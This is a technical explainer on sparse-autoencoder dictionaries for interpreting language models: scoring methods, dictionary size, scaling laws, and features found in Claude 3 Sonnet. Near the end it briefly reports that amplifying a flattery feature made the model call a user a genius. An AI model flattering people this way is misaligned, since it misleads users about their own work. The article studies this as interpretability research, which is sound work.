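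Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar procedure on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and GPT-3.5 predicting the activations. They used stronger comparisons than neurons alone: random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. In the early layers their features scored far higher than all of these. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The researchers could not tell whether the autoencoders work less well in later layers or whether the features there are harder to describe, since many are best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see.

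Scores can also vary widely between features even when the average is high. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The one that scored −0.11 had the vague description "actions performed by a subject or object", while the one that scored 0.55 responds to the letter W and words that begin with it.

Researchers have since developed scoring methods that need less compute, including five in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In one, which the research group EleutherAI calls detection, a language model reads a few excerpts and picks out those on which the feature should fire. This allows tests on much more text, but yes-or-no answers give little information about how strongly the feature fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, demonstrated the problem on 80 artificial features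 by comparing a correct description of each with one that swapped the strong and medium cases. Yes-or-no scoring gave the correct description the higher score for at most 22 of the 80. Their own test, which asks a language model to rank three excerpts by strength, did so for all 80.

### Predicting the promoted tokens

A description of when a feature fires should also help predict its effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude each description along with 100 possible next tokens, half chosen at random and half from those the feature promotes most strongly. Claude had to say whether each token would plausibly follow when the feature fires. It averaged 74% accuracy for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

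The 74% is only about halfway from chance to a perfect score, but the gap between features and neurons is informative because the autoencoder's training doesn't use the output weights. The median for neurons was just 53%, so a minority of fairly predictable neurons probably raises their average. The test is a little easier than it sounds, because Claude had seen the feature's ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the description. The researchers excluded those ten from the test, but the next fifty often resemble them. If the first ten are all fragments of Arabic characters, a description that mentions Arabic output will score well even without any information about the feature's inputs.

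### How much of the layer the dictionary reproduces

The scores so far concern one feature at a time, and a dictionary of clear features could still omit most of what the layer does. The researchers therefore replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the transformer became at predicting text. They expressed the result as a share:

loss recovered = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L)

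Here L is the loss of the intact transformer, Lᵣ is the loss with the reconstructed activations, and L₀ is the loss when the layer's activations are all set to zero. A perfect reconstruction gives 100%, and a reconstruction no better than zeros gives 0%. The main dictionary recovered 79%.

The 79% depends on its baseline, which is the first reason not to read it as the share of the layer that is now understood. The rest of the transformer never learned to work with an inactive MLP layer, so setting the layer to zero may do unusual damage and make any replacement look good. Bricken and colleagues consider the percentage an overestimate for this reason, and they could reach similarly high figures by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer. Nanda's dictionary recovered 92% by the same formula, and removing all of its ultra-rare features lowered this only to 91%. He also found that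 replacing the activations with their average, which is the same for every token, recovered 25%. Measured from that baseline, his 92% becomes (92 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 89%. If the average did equally well in the Anthropic model, its 79% would become 72%.

Even with a fair baseline, the figure would measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations, not how well people understand its features. The reconstruction uses the exact strength of every feature on every token, including weak activations that do not fit the descriptions and features that nobody can describe. A dictionary that copied the 512 neurons would be useless, yet it would recover 100% of the loss. Loss recovered is therefore informative only with evidence that the features are interpretable. The researchers also expect a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would require more features than the last.

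As a better measure, Bricken and colleagues proposed replacing the activations with ones that a language model predicts from the descriptions. They did not try it because of the cost. They estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran this kind of test on a larger model. They replaced an MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider and sparser layer trained to approximate it, and then had a language model simulate the transcoder's features from their descriptions. This increased the loss by an amount statistically similar to setting the layer's output to zero. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

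This result is much worse than the 79% might suggest, perhaps partly because of false alarms. If descriptions of 3,636 features each fit 1% of tokens by mistake, about 36 features would be wrongly marked active on each token, on average. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the descriptions need more detail. Their result shows that the short descriptions captured little of the layer's function, but not that the features are polysemantic, because a feature that captures a single concept can still have a poor description.

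Deeper models also perform worse when reconstructions replace their activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream after one early layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among) rose from 25 to 40. The features were therefore missing a good deal of the information the model uses to predict the next token.

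### Matches in the second transformer

The Arabic feature had a close counterpart in the second transformer. To see whether this was typical, Bricken and colleagues repeated the search for every feature in the main dictionary. The median correlation with the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 in the same search for neurons.

The four features examined in detail all had correlations well above 0.72, so they were easier to reproduce than the typical feature. If two features fire equally often and are simply on or off, a correlation of 0.72 means that they share about 72% of their firings. Such features are very similar but not the same, and half of the dictionary falls below this level. The researchers suggest that a low correlation may occur because the two dictionaries divide a concept differently or because the two transformers represent different things. The autoencoder's random start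 is another source of variation, and the comparison cannot separate its effect from the other two.

As the Arabic feature showed, two features can have similar activations but different output weights. The most extreme case is a pair that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their effects on the whole vocabulary correlate negatively. Both strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and they differ only in small effects on tokens that were already implausible. To test whether such differences were generally harmless, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by its effect on the token that actually came next and compared the products across the two models. By this measure, features that fired together usually helped predict the same tokens.

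Some of the features also resemble neurons in less similar models. Anthropic researchers had earlier found neurons for base64, hexadecimal and all-caps text in one-layer models with a different activation function, and this transformer has features for all three. These parallels make it less likely that the features are accidents of one design, although they come from browsing rather than a systematic search.

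### What beating neurons establishes

There is strong evidence that this transformer's features are more monosemantic than its neurons. The features did better by a wide margin in the blinded annotator's scores, the output-token test and the comparison with the second model. But the median neuron scored 0, so the neurons were easy to beat. In the later layers that Cunningham and colleagues studied, an older method did about as well as the autoencoder.

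Averages over features can also make a dictionary look better than it is, because they give a feature that hardly contributes to the reconstruction the same weight as one that dominates it. Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders and ranked each one's features by their average share of the total activation. Using descriptions of the features, a language model correctly ordered three excerpts by activation strength 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. Random ordering would succeed one time in six. The descriptions therefore worked slightly less well for the dominant features, which matter most for explaining the bulk of a model's activity, though the gap was even smaller for the ReLU design that Bricken and colleagues used.

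A more basic difficulty is that "monosemantic" has several meanings. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) distinguishes criteria that researchers treat as interchangeable, such as firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description, playing a single causal role and not being divisible into smaller components. On its account, a monosemantic unit must correspond to one causally relevant variable in the model, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The 2023 scores mostly test for coherent inputs and short descriptions. They provide evidence about causal role only through the promoted tokens, and they do not test divisibility at all, so a feature for all Arabic script and a feature for one Arabic prefix could both score 14.

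The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* objects that ranking features by how easily people can explain them assumes that the model's units have single, explicable meanings. If some of the model's true features match no human concept, a dictionary that recovered them faithfully would score worse than one that replaced them with familiar categories. The comparison with neurons still holds as a measure of readability, which is useful to someone inspecting a model, but a high score cannot show that the dictionary has found the units the model uses.

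Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable, feature by feature, as larger ones. The scores therefore don't show that a dictionary must be overcomplete. The smaller dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so the extra features helped by covering more of what the layer represents.

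## Dictionaries from one to 256 times the layer's width

Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries ranging from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072. They called the eight-fold expansion "modest" and never presented it as the best.

The eight-fold autoencoder was a practical size, with about 4 million weights compared with about 134 million in the largest. Small dictionaries take little compute to train, so the researchers could try more settings. They had also chosen a one-layer transformer partly because it probably has fewer true features than a deeper one, which gave a small dictionary some chance of covering them all.

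The factor also depends on which width the number of features is divided by. The residual stream of this transformer is 128 numbers wide. The MLP layer reads from the stream, computes its 512 neurons and adds its output back to the stream, so 4,096 features are 8 times the width of the MLP layer but 32 times the width of the stream. The autoencoder reconstructs the 512 neurons, so 8 is the natural factor for its task, but its features can affect the transformer's predictions only through the 128 numbers that the layer adds to the stream. The choice of width matters when comparing studies, because many later autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream directly. In a transformer with these proportions, a factor of 32 on the stream gives the same number of features as a factor of 8 on the neurons.

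### One base64 feature becomes three

Base64 is the clearest example of how features change with dictionary size. The 512-feature dictionary has one base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three, which together seem to cover everything the single feature fired on, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

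One of the three fires mostly on letters and is the base64 feature the researchers tested in detail. Another fires mostly on digits. Both promote nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives much less support to digits. This is probably because the tokenizer joins neighboring digits into one token, so it would split "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". After a single-digit token, the next token therefore does not start with a digit. The split between letters and digits reflects this pattern, which helps the transformer predict even a random string.

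It was not obvious what the remaining feature responded to. One clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg". Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, and three spaces become "ICAg", so this token stands for six spaces in a row. When the researchers decoded the strings on which the feature fired most strongly, they found stretches of readable ASCII text, which they did not find in the top examples for the letter and digit features. They had not been looking for a distinction between base64 that encodes text and base64 that encodes other data.

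The three features have similar directions in the dictionary, as one would expect if they have similar effects on the output. Their encoder rows are also similar, but less so, which helps keep each feature from firing on the others' tokens.

### Words in context

Features for technical writing split too. In the 512-feature dictionary, one feature fires on "the" in mathematical prose and promotes general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The 16,384-feature dictionary has narrower versions. One for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge" and "spacetime". These differences suggest that the transformer uses the finer distinctions.

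To trace such splits, Bricken and colleagues linked features from different dictionaries when their activations were similar enough. A feature at one dictionary size could split, and some of its parts could merge with parts of other features at the next size, so the links did not form a tree.

Splitting may also explain why many of the strongest features in the smallest dictionary fire on a single token, apparently in every context. One fires on " P", the first token of a word such as " Pattern" when the tokenizer splits it into " P" and "attern". Such a feature is puzzling because the transformer can learn which tokens usually follow " P" through the direct path from the input token to the output, without using its MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues think the transformer has many features for " P" in different contexts, and that a dictionary with 512 entries is too small to separate them.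 In a larger dictionary they found several such features, with different effects on the output.

This explanation fits, but the evidence for it is weaker than for base64. The researchers found the narrower " P" features by searching the dictionary by hand, not with their similarity measure. Single-token features were also more numerous in the dictionary for the transformer with shuffled weights, so some of them may reflect the text rather than anything the transformer learned.

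Some behavior shows up only in the larger dictionaries. In one of them, a sequence of features reproduces a phrase common in software licenses, "merchantability or fitness for a particular purpose". Each feature in the sequence promotes the token that makes the next one fire. The transformer has apparently memorized the phrase, but the small dictionaries lack features specific enough to show this.

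### Why no score picked the size

The largest dictionary recovered 94.5% of the loss, compared with 79% for the eight-fold one. Both belong to a series of six that the researchers trained with a fixed L1 weight (0.004 for the largest), so a weaker penalty does not explain the difference. But the number of active features can still vary at a fixed weight, and part of the gain could come from more features being active at once. The unrecovered share fell from 21% to 5.5% as the dictionary grew 32-fold. If the decline was steady, each doubling removed about a quarter of what remained.

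Loss recovered therefore gave no basis for choosing an expansion factor of eight, or any other in this range. As dictionaries grew, they also continued to reveal more features and rarer ones, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that they had not found all the features in the layer.

The researchers had hoped to find a single score for how good a dictionary was. One idea was to minimize total information, the information in the autoencoder plus the information needed to describe the activations with it, because a good dictionary should allow a short description. But the total did not generally correlate with interpretability or sparsity. Some dictionaries with hundreds of active features per token had a lower total than sparser ones because they reconstructed the activations more accurately.

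A rough calculation shows how that can happen. Halving the error in each of the layer's 512 numbers saves about one bit per number, or 512 bits per token. Naming one of 4,096 features takes 12 bits, and recording its strength might take another 4. The autoencoder could then turn on 32 more features for every token without increasing the total number of bits. Nobody can make sense of a token with so many active features, but the score doesn't measure interpretability.

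The researchers instead read features by hand, checked the reconstruction error, and tested their methods on toy data whose true features they knew. They also looked at feature density, the share of tokens on which each feature fires. A good dictionary had many features outside the ultra-rare cluster, and these extended to low frequencies. This was quick to check, but it worked less well for large dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty. There the ultra-rare cluster overlapped with the other features, and the researchers had to use other properties to separate them. These rough guides can reveal a bad dictionary, but they do not identify the best size.

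### The same features at different resolutions

Bricken and colleagues came to think that the exact number of features matters less than it first seems. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, because features with similar effects on the output tend to have similar directions. On this view, a small dictionary has too few entries to represent each member of a cluster separately, so it returns one broader feature for the whole cluster. A larger dictionary divides the cluster into more specific features.

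A small, coarse dictionary can still be useful. In the 512-feature dictionary, four features describe how the transformer writes simple HTML. Each promotes tokens that activate another. This system is small enough to draw, but it does not cover what happens after an attribute such as "href". The corresponding system in the 4,096-feature dictionary is much more complex. The researchers suggest using a coarse dictionary to find a category of behavior, then a finer one to study the details.

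The comparison with maps assumes that narrow features together cover everything covered by the broad feature they replace. The base64 features seem to do this, but three features for one unusually distinct format are not much evidence about dictionaries in general. Features also merge between sizes, which complicates the comparison. There may be no finest scale, because the transformer might represent some concepts as a continuous range rather than as separate features. Larger dictionaries could then keep dividing that range without ever reaching its true parts. Splitting alone cannot show whether the narrower features are basic units.

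### Scaling up

Bricken and colleagues left open how the ideal expansion factor changes as the model grows. They also warned about the compute required, since a factor of 100 for an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons would mean an autoencoder with about 20 billion weights.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied the effect of dictionary size more systematically in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders with up to 16 million features on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and models in the GPT-4 family. They replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps the k strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. This let them change the dictionary's size while holding the number of active features constant.

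They found that the error falls smoothly as the dictionary grows. With 32 active features per token, the formula they fitted to the GPT-4 autoencoders works out to roughly

error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 · n^(−0.163)

Here n is the number of features, and always predicting the average activation would give an error of 1. The formula gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,072 features and 0.30 for 16 million. Each doubling of n removes about 11% of the error above 0.20, but no number of features can remove the last 0.20. The researchers suggest that this remaining error may come from unstructured noise in the activations or from some other kind of structure.

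In this formula, a larger dictionary always has a lower error, so the choice of size depends on when the next doubling no longer justifies the extra computation. For GPT-2 small, the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.6, which means that doubling the dictionary takes about 1.5 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about twice the computation, so the total computation roughly triples.

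Gao and colleagues also point out that comparing reconstruction errors across dictionary sizes is unfair. With more entries to choose from, an autoencoder can fit an activation more closely using the same number of active features. An infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each token's activation perfectly with one active feature but reveal nothing about the model's structure.

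They therefore ran three other tests. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. They also checked whether simple patterns of tokens could predict when a feature fires, and whether removing a feature affected only a few possible output tokens. Larger dictionaries generally did better on all three tests. These results are better evidence for large dictionaries than reconstruction error is, although a larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a feature that happens to suit a given task.

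The results only partly answer the question that Bricken and colleagues left open. With the number of active features held constant, larger language models needed more dictionary features to reach the same error. But larger models also have wider layers, so the required ratio of dictionary features to layer width does not necessarily grow.

When the 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The autoencoder still scored 98.2% on the loss-recovered formula. The zero baseline inflates this score even more than it does the one-layer figures, because here it removes the whole residual stream rather than the output of one MLP layer.

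### What larger dictionaries do worse

Larger dictionaries do worse on some other tests. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven autoencoder designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream is 2,304 numbers wide, these sizes are expansion factors of about 2, 7 and 28. Loss recovered and automated interpretability scores generally rose with size, but most designs became worse at isolating a concept in a small group of features.

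In one of these tests, the researchers took a classifier that was meant to predict people's professions but had also learned to rely on their gender. They removed a small number of gender-related features, typically 20, and measured how much the classifier improved. For most designs, larger dictionaries gave smaller improvements. This pattern persisted when the researchers varied the number of features removed, so it doesn't seem to arise simply because 20 features are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. They suspect that splitting had spread the concept of gender over more features.

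The larger dictionaries may also have had too little training. All sizes were trained on the same 500 million tokens, but at the rate Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-2 small, a dictionary 16 times as large needs about five times as many tokens to converge. Undertraining is probably not the whole explanation, because the Matryoshka autoencoder generally improved with size on the gender test despite having the same number of tokens. It learns a series of nested dictionaries at once, so its broad features do not have to disappear when narrower ones are added. The harm therefore seems to come from how most designs use the extra entries rather than from their number.

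Very wide dictionaries also have less reliable features. Tian and colleagues ran their sensitivity test on dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and found that the average was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features, but between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The decline remained after they accounted for how rarely the features fire. This counts against the simplest version of the map comparison, in which a finer dictionary only adds detail. Other, narrower features may fire on some of the missing cases, but a person relying on one feature would still miss them.

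### Expansion factors in later work

Researchers still choose the factor based on convention, the compute required, and trial and error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give 16, 32 and 64 as typical factors and call 32 standard. A factor of 32 means 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

Recent papers still use smaller factors. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 4,096 features for 512 dimensions, as the 2023 study did, but on a different model, the small Pythia-70M. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) uses a factor of 32 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. To save time, it uses only 8 for a design that trains several nested dictionaries.

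The studies that compared several sizes reached different answers:

- *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports diminishing returns, with the balance between sparsity and prediction loss leveling off at a factor of about 60. In preliminary tests on a much smaller model, a factor of 5 was enough.
- *Less is Enough* (2026) uses features of Llama 3.1 8B to generate varied training data. Its results did not depend much on the dictionary size, over a range of factors from 4 to 32.
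- *ELROND* (2026) settles on a factor of 1 for an image generator. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 entries, the share in use fell from 73% to 14%.

The *ELROND* result is weaker evidence against large dictionaries than it appears, because its autoencoder had to represent only one concept, "monster", and used gradients rather than activations. The number of entries in use also rose from 1,497 to 9,228 with no sign of leveling off. A factor of 1 was the most efficient, but a larger dictionary could capture more.

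In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) studied models that outline tumors in brain scans, using autoencoders 8, 16 and 32 times the layer's width. They set the average number of active features to 32 each time. The features were broad and harder to interpret at 8 times the width, while at 32 times the concepts were more fragmented and a much larger share of the features were dead. They chose 16 as the best balance between reconstruction, active features and interpretability.

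That is a sensible way to choose, but it relies partly on judgment. The researchers measured reconstruction and dead features at each size but did not report interpretability scores for the comparison. They also describe splitting both as a source of more monosemantic features and as excessive fragmentation. Both descriptions can be right, because a split helps someone who wants to find every kind of tumor boundary but leaves someone who wants a single feature for "tumor" with several to find.

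The table sets out the main signs that a dictionary is too small or too large for its purpose.

| What to check | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the features | Broad features that merge several contexts, such as one for every " P" | Narrow fragments of a concept that a person would treat as one |
| Reconstruction | High error and low loss recovered | Error keeps falling, so it gives no warning |
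| Unused features | Usually few | Often many, as Ahmed and colleagues found at a factor of 32 |
| Reliability of a single feature | Fires across a broad range of cases | Misses more of the cases it should cover, as Tian and colleagues found |
| Removing a concept | Removing one feature may affect other concepts too | The concept may be spread over many features |
| Cost | Little training, but rare concepts are missing | More weights and more training tokens |

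Unused features alone are an unreliable sign that a dictionary is too large, because their number depends heavily on the training method. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they took no precautions, but only 7% were dead in their 16-million-feature autoencoder. They had initialized each encoder row to align with its decoder direction and added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Small dictionaries can also waste features on duplicates. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports about 247 duplicates among the 3,072 features of a four-fold ReLU dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M, but only about 15 with TopK.

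An autoencoder with the right number of entries can still miss most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 entries and set the number of active features to match the data. All four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones.

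## Dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a dictionary from a one-layer transformer, which left open whether the method would work on a model that people use. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They found features for concepts far more abstract than Arabic script, such as errors in code and inner conflict. But even their largest dictionary, with 34 million entries, lacked features for many things the model could write about.

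### Three dictionaries for one layer

The researchers trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. The autoencoders' training data included no images and none of the dialogues between a person and an assistant that Anthropic had used to fine-tune the model.

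The design was the one from 2023 with a different penalty. In 2023 every feature direction had to have length one. The new version allows any length but multiplies each strength by the length of its direction:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

Doubling d₁ and halving f₁ leaves f₁‖d₁‖ the same, so making the directions longer gives no advantage in training. In an April 2024 update on its training methods, Anthropic called this probably the most important change since 2023. With the older method, large dictionaries often had many dead features or near-copies of the same feature.

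| Entries in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live features. In April the team had reported that fewer than 1% of its features were dead at the end of training, so the high share of dead features seems to have appeared with larger dictionaries or a larger model. The researchers counted a feature as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens, so some of the 65% counted as dead in the largest dictionary may just fire rarely. A feature that fires at random on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of not firing in such a sample.

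In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance was therefore unexplained, and fully explaining one token could require reading a few hundred feature descriptions. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, notes that the usual rule of thumb was 20 to 100 active features. Joseph Bloom replied that the right number might be high, or might depend on the size of the model, and that nobody had shown that a lower number was better.

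Nobody outside Anthropic can compute the expansion factor, because the company has not published the width of the model's residual stream. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, offers some guesses. If the stream had about 12,000 dimensions, like GPT-3's, the three dictionaries' expansion factors would be roughly 83, 333 and 2,833. A generous guess of 30,000 dimensions gives at least 33, 133 and 1,133. These factors should be compared with 32, the size of the 2023 dictionary relative to its own model's residual stream, rather than with that year's factor of 8. By the generous guess, the smallest Sonnet dictionary is about as overcomplete as the 2023 one, and the largest would have about 400 live features per dimension.

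### How scaling laws set size and training length

For a given layer, the computation needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. A fixed amount of computation can therefore train a large dictionary for few steps or a small one for many. To find the best balance, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with many combinations of feature count and step count, and recorded which one reached the lowest loss for each amount of computation.

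The lowest achievable loss fell as a power law as the compute budget grew. The best number of features and the best number of training steps also followed power laws, both rising with the budget, with the number of features rising somewhat faster. Power laws appear as straight lines when both axes are logarithmic. Because the budget is proportional to the number of features times the number of steps, the exponents for these two quantities must add up to one. If they were 0.55 for features and 0.45 for steps, for example, the best use of a budget 100 times larger would be to train about 12.6 times as many features for 7.9 times as many steps.

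Lines like these can be extended to compute budgets too large for trial and error, and the researchers used them to choose the number of training steps for the 34-million-feature run. They also extrapolated the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and then tried a narrow range of values around the prediction. The learning rate had to fall as the budget grew.

The method finds the lowest loss, which may not give the most interpretable dictionary. Templeton and colleagues report that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they had "little confidence" that loss was the best measure. In an example from the April update, training twice as long with half as many features sometimes changed both parts of the loss, the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty, by less than 1%, but lowered the number of active features by 30%, a difference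 that a person reading the features would notice.

The scaling laws also cannot determine the weight on the L1 penalty, because losses computed with different weights are not comparable. For a dictionary of 131,072 features trained on a four-layer model, raising the weight from 2 to 10 reduced active features per token from 82 to 9 and the loss recovered from 96% to 84%. The team chose a weight of 5 for Sonnet because it had produced useful features in earlier work.

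### Specificity on a four-point scale

The formulas that scored Arabic and DNA in 2023 don't work for concepts such as tourist attractions, which have no characteristic alphabet. Templeton and colleagues instead gave a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, a description of a feature and about 1,000 passages on which the feature fired, and asked it to rate each one:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The concept is irrelevant to the whole passage |
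| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the token where the feature fires |
| 2 | It is loosely related to that token, or related to the text nearby |
| 3 | The feature cleanly identifies the text on which it fires |

The four features tested were the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Text that activated a feature strongly was rated a close match for its description. The transit feature fired strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. Ratings were lower for text that activated a feature weakly. The bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on instructions for putting a mechanical part through particular holes.

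However, most activations are weak. The critique points out that, by the researchers' own ratings, text at the bridge feature's median activation is irrelevant to the Golden Gate Bridge. Burget concludes from the same plots that the features are trustworthy only above an activation level of about 0.3 to 0.4, which few activations reach.

Templeton and colleagues repeat the 2023 argument that the strongest activations matter most. They also found that rounding weak activations down to zero could improve specificity without substantially increasing reconstruction error. One commenter on the critique agreed that weak activations matter less but objected that they are still part of the model's computation. If a bridge feature contributes to something other than bridges when it is weakly active, someone who understands only its strong activations will misread that part of the computation.

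Rounding is a reasonable compromise for anyone who wants a detector, since a feature with a cutoff can fit its label even if the raw feature does not. However, a higher cutoff makes the detector miss more cases. The ratings also don't measure how specific a typical feature is, because the researchers chose these four features for their straightforward meanings.

### The bridge in other languages and in pictures

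The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to text about the bridge in languages other than English. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every example they showed, the feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

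The feature also fires on photographs of the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, but the autoencoder was trained only on text, so it could not have learned to match pictures with words. The model itself must represent a picture of the bridge and a sentence about it along similar directions. This is some of the best evidence in the study that a feature can respond to a concept and not just a set of tokens. That possibility could hardly be tested with the 2023 features for scripts and character strings.

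On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in many languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Each has a fairly clear meaning, but the model represents the bridge at that token as a sum of all five and many weaker features.

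The researchers tested the features' influence by clamping their activations at every token. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its highest observed activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping the transit feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

These strengths are far outside any that occur in real text. Templeton and colleagues say that interesting effects usually required such strengths, perhaps because a feature normally acts together with related features and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the output became nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Clamping a feature at 10 times its maximum shows which way it pushes the model, but not how much it contributes at its usual strength.

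### A feature for errors in code

For a more abstract case, the researchers chose programming, where mistakes can be defined exactly. They gave the model a short Python function that adds two numbers called "left" and "right" but misspells "right" as "rihgt". One feature in the smallest dictionary fired almost continuously once the misspelled name appeared.

The researchers tried to rule out other interpretations of the feature. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it is not specific to Python. It did not fire on "turn rihgt" in a set of English directions, so it is not a general detector of typing errors. It fired on code errors other than misspellings, including division by zero, a call to repeat a message −1 times, adding text to a number, and asserting that 1 equals 2.

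They then clamped the feature to three times its maximum on correct code, and the model produced a false error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on the code with the misspelling, the model printed 3, which the function would have returned for 1 and 2 without the bug. The autoencoder never produces a negative activation by itself, so the second test amounts to subtracting the feature's direction from the stream.

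Both results would also fit a feature that meant "an error message is coming", much as the 2023 DNA feature may have meant "DNA comes next". Another test counts somewhat against this narrower reading. The researchers added Python's prompt for a new line of code to the end of the text and clamped the feature to the same negative value, and the model rewrote the function with the correct spelling. They say this result is sensitive to the details of the prompt. They also suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of errors, so this one probably doesn't cover them all.

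Another feature responds to functions that add. It fires on a function's name if the body adds two numbers or calls another function that adds, but not if the body multiplies two numbers. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped the addition feature to five times its maximum. The model then output 3 and described the function as returning the sum.

The dictionaries also contain many features related to safety, including ones for security flaws, secrecy and flattery. When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses", the model, with the flattery feature set to five times its maximum activation, praised the user as a genius. Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the existence of such features. They consider it more informative to study when the features are active, because a model trained on many stories about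 betrayal will represent betrayal whether or not it is inclined to betray anyone.

### Features in the middle of a calculation

The study also looked for features that affect the model's output at their natural strength. The researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set one active feature at a time to zero. They measured how much each change lowered the score of the right answer, Sacramento, relative to Albany. The five features with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are intermediate concepts a person would use to reach the answer.

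Most of these features were not especially active. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. When the researchers instead asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as one would expect if the model uses them to find the state.

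Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the most influential features related mainly to the input or output, or were about trivia questions and places in general.

A more systematic experiment in the April update used a smaller, four-layer model. The team took tokens on which a feature was active, either removed the feature or doubled its strength, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. These changes worsened predictions more than other, statistically similar changes to the activations, which supports the view that the model uses these directions, though not that each one has a single meaning.

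### A hundred features against a hundred neurons

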